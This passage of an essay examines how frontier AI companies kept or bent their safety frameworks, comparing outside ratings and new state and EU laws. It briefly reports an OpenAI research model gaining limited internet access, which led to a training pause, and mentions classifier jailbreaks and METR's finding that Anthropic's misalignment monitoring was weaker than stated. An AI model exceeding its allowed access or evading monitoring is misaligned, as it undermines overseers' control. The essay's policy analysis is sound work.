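Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how one reads its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project says this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but later acknowledged that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

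Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, its interpretation makes the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to evaluate. It could therefore keep releasing such models without ever establishing that the safeguards are required.

The evidence against Google is more circumstantial. Its Frontier Safety Framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that its existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had carried out additional evaluations and that these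 confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. That would make Google's first answer wrong but not prove a breach. If Google did the additional evaluations before the launch, it may have done what its framework required. The complaint would then be that nobody outside the company could see the results.

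None of the three companies defended itself by invoking an escape clause, although OpenAI has one. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are fairly demanding, and a company that wants to release a model can avoid them by arguing that its rule never applied. Outsiders who watch only for formal announcements of relaxed safeguards would have missed all three cases.

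### Costs that companies did accept

Hermle and Leicht's prediction fits the pause commitment well, but the RSP also led Anthropic to do things it might not otherwise have done. Karnofsky believes that without something very like it, the company would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. After researchers built the classifiers, other teams had to fit them into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and get partners to use the same protections. When someone later proposed loosening a classifier, colleagues would point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

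The policy clearly changed what people at Anthropic worked on, but how much it reduced the risk is disputed. Habryka guessed that roughly ten hours of effort would get round any model's restrictions. Other commenters replied that the jailbreak he cited concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had excluded when it announced the safeguards. One of the people behind that jailbreak said they later found a general method that also worked for biology, after about 40 hours of work. They reported it and Anthropic fixed it. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

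The Roadmap has had some early success without the threat of a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, with an automated system that it compared with several months of bug bounty results. Another goal, which it had met by April, was only to launch some ambitious security projects. Anthropic chose these goals and decided when it had met them, and neither required it to hold back a model.

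In August 2026, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. The September pause shows that OpenAI will accept some delay when something has visibly gone wrong, but an if-then commitment is supposed to take effect before anything does.

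Anthropic's pause is more surprising, since it came nine months after the company gave up its promise to pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November the company suspended the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but now thinks that developers need to slow down. He presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation he would like to see, not as something the RSP required.

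In February, Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow development significantly because of a policy like the RSP. Neither the September pause nor the November one contradicts this. But Anthropic's decision does count against the stronger economic claim that investors leave a company no room for restraint, particularly as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. How strongly it counts depends on how long the pause lasts and what it costs, which nobody could know in the first week. Anthropic also remains free to end the pause at any time.

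## What do outside ratings and new laws add?

The companies wrote their own frameworks and mostly judged for themselves whether they had followed them. Nonprofits now score or review the companies' safety practices, and several governments have turned parts of the frameworks into legal duties.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's ratings go back to *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, an essay its founder, Siméon Campos, published in October 2023. Campos objected that the new policies ignored established standards such as ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk. In nuclear power or aviation, an operator sets the highest acceptable probability for an accident of a given severity, then works out which safeguards keep the risk below that level. The first RSP had capability thresholds and safeguards but no stated level of acceptable risk, so nobody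 could check whether the safeguards were sufficient.

A year later SaferAI called version 2.0 of the RSP a step backwards. Anthropic put that version into effect on 15 October 2024, before the 2026 rewrite that dropped the pause commitment. Version 1.0 had defined early signs of autonomous replication as a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks, while version 2.0 described abilities in words, such as automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Outsiders could have seen when a model reached a fixed score, although that score might have turned out to be the wrong trigger, given how quickly models outgrew Anthropic's simpler tests.

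In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from high-risk industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them and setting limits, reducing them, and governing the decisions. Each framework gets between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, in steps of 10 to 25 points. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

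For one criterion, the scorers checked whether each company had defined, at least in words, the most risk it would accept in each domain. Meta got 75 percent because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50 percent. It gives a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but sets no limit for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction. Google DeepMind got 10 percent because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

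A companion criterion calls for a probability as well as a severity, for instance less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company scored above 10 percent on this. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what chance of it would be acceptable. A company willing to accept a one-in-twenty chance of such harm could publish the same definition as one willing to accept only a one-in-a-million chance.

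### What the scores show

Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI was second with 33 percent, but the scale is too coarse for a one-point gap to mean much. Anthropic scored higher on governance (49 percent against 35), and OpenAI on identifying and analysing risks.

The weakest areas were fairly basic. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10 percent. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. Most frameworks also did not provide for an executive risk officer or an internal audit of AI risk management.

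SaferAI concedes that its benchmark is aspirational, so these low scores may partly reflect an unrealistic standard. To see what was feasible, SaferAI combined the best scores any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of them would score 54 percent, three times the median. It would reach 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on risk analysis. SaferAI suggests that companies could borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear operators today, whereas good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

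The ranking warrants some caution. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 percent. The study discloses this, but a group that helps draft a framework will naturally include things it later gives points for. The criteria also measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good, so a company can get credit for a threshold set too high to catch anything. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its RSP, whose policy on halting development earned 50 percent, a joint top score. Anthropic has since removed the pause commitment.

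The scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one framework than for ranking companies. Google DeepMind's second framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration in AI research. The third refers only to "historical rates" and replaces three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. SaferAI could not find a clear justification for these changes.

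### Grading the company instead of the document

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers much more than frameworks. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains, from public material and a company survey. Its expert panel then graded each domain. No company scored above a C+. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with scores of 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

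This method can show when a company's conduct is worse than its framework. SaferAI gave xAI 16 percent, close to the median, and rated its framework above Google DeepMind's on defining risk tolerance. But the institute's panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. Conversely, Google DeepMind came well ahead of Meta in the index but slightly behind it in SaferAI's study, which gives no credit for safety research or for documentation outside the framework.

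This breadth makes the grades harder to interpret. They combine catastrophic risks with matters such as military contracts, for which reviewers criticised Anthropic. The experts choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot work out why a company got a 2.0 rather than a 2.3. SaferAI, by contrast, publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores. Some of the institute's graders also lead advocacy groups. Companies with poor grades will point this out, although it doesn't make the graders wrong.

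### Reviewing evidence the public cannot see

METR's October review had a much narrower subject, the section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic argues there that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through a whole model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment. It rates the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in February, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

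*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version of that report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If so, the case for low risk weakens as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay as good as they are. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

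The review still had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's report, so they could more easily find gaps in the company's argument than facts it had left out. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. For the larger November assessment of AI research, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

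### Does a good score reward good drafting?

A company can raise its SaferAI score just by describing its practices better, and a company with strong internal practices can score badly because it describes them too briefly. SaferAI acknowledges both problems, and Anthropic provides an example of each.

All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. Yet Anthropic let METR publish a harsh review uncut, so in this case its practice was better than its framework. Its practice was worse in another case, which Anthropic disclosed in August. Its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier, and SaferAI could not have found this gap by reading the RSP.

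SaferAI argues in its defence that companies should state these practices publicly, because regulators and customers have to rely on what is written down. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of safety. Outsiders can learn little from a vague framework about what a company will do, whatever the company does internally. A framework's wording also matters more once a state can sue over it.

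### California enforces the companies' own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. In the framework, they must explain how they set and assess capability thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside evaluators, secure their model weights and manage risks from internal use. The Act does not set any of the capability thresholds.

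*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The office also receives regular summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation.

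A company may still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The justification does not have to be a good one, but the requirement would have forced Google DeepMind and xAI to explain edits like the ones SaferAI found.

The fine is small for the companies concerned. At the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and the share is smaller for larger companies. Several violations could add up, but SaferAI's study notes that it remains unclear what counts as one. The disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex came a month after the law took effect, and OpenAI argued in its defence that its own wording was ambiguous. Holding companies to what they have written gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague words such as "may".

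New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must write and publish their own frameworks and report any critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the companies.

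Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors examine. An audit that covers only procedures, like the annual check in Anthropic's RSP, can confirm that a company kept its promises even if those promises were inadequate.

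### Anthropic's second framework

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. The company said the RSP would remain its voluntary safety policy. SaferAI had both documents and scored the RSP because it was more comprehensive.

The duty to comply therefore applies to the thinner document. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the RSP two months later, it did not have to change the framework that California enforces. Readers who heard that safety frameworks had become legally binding could easily have assumed that this meant the better-known RSP.

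The compliance framework is narrower than the RSP in some respects, but Anthropic says it covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, which version 3.0 of the RSP leaves out. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A knowingly false Risk Report would probably break that rule even though the RSP is voluntary, but changing an RSP promise would not.

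### Europe sets a minimum

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign the code.

Under the Code, companies still write their own thresholds, but the thresholds have to meet certain standards. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on capabilities, explain why the risk below a given tier is acceptable, and include a safety margin. Their frameworks must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They may proceed with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The company still makes that judgment, but the rule is close to the if-then commitment that several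 companies have since weakened.

Independent evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The EU's AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model. A signatory can revise its framework if it records what changed and why, but the revised version must still satisfy the Code.

The Act caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and enforcement powers start in August 2026. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. A fine of that size could plausibly change a release decision, if the AI Office is willing to impose it.

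### How much should the law prescribe?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued for rules that leave the technical choices open, because legislators would otherwise have to choose detailed standards before anyone knows which ones work. In an October 2024 article in *TIME*, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI, agreed that developers should have to disclose their models' capabilities and their safety arguments, and protect whistleblowers. They could agree on this because disclosure helps whichever of them is right.

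The history of biology testing supports Ball here. If a legislature had written the quick tests of 2023 into law, companies would have had to keep running them after they stopped being informative. But disclosure changes a company's behaviour only if somebody can act on the information. Anthropic publicly announced that it was dropping its pause commitment, and no American regulator had the power to require it to keep one.

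*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues the opposite, proposing that US federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face real penalties. The proposal would stop developers from choosing their own thresholds or lowering them when a rival did.

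The proposal gives the agencies six months to publish the levels, which looks optimistic when the best available practices score 39 percent on risk analysis. But a legislature could require a risk officer, an internal auditor and a board committee now, without waiting for better science, since other industries have used them for decades. It could also decide how much risk is acceptable, which is as much a political question as a technical one. SaferAI found that no company documented a process for setting its own risk tolerance, and almost none described seeking outside guidance.

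According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress as of 4 December 2026, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden a good deal of state law. For that reason, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. A weak federal law that overrode state law could leave the companies with fewer duties than they have now.

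Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a middle course in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise the firms and could withdraw their licences. This would let testing methods change quickly without letting developers decide how much risk the public should bear.

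However, a developer that chooses and pays its regulator has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The government would have to notice the leniency before a disaster revealed it, which is difficult when such disasters are supposed to be extremely rare. It would need its own examiners who understand frontier models, and they are scarce. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives the incident reports. Ball, an adviser on the project, went to OpenAI.
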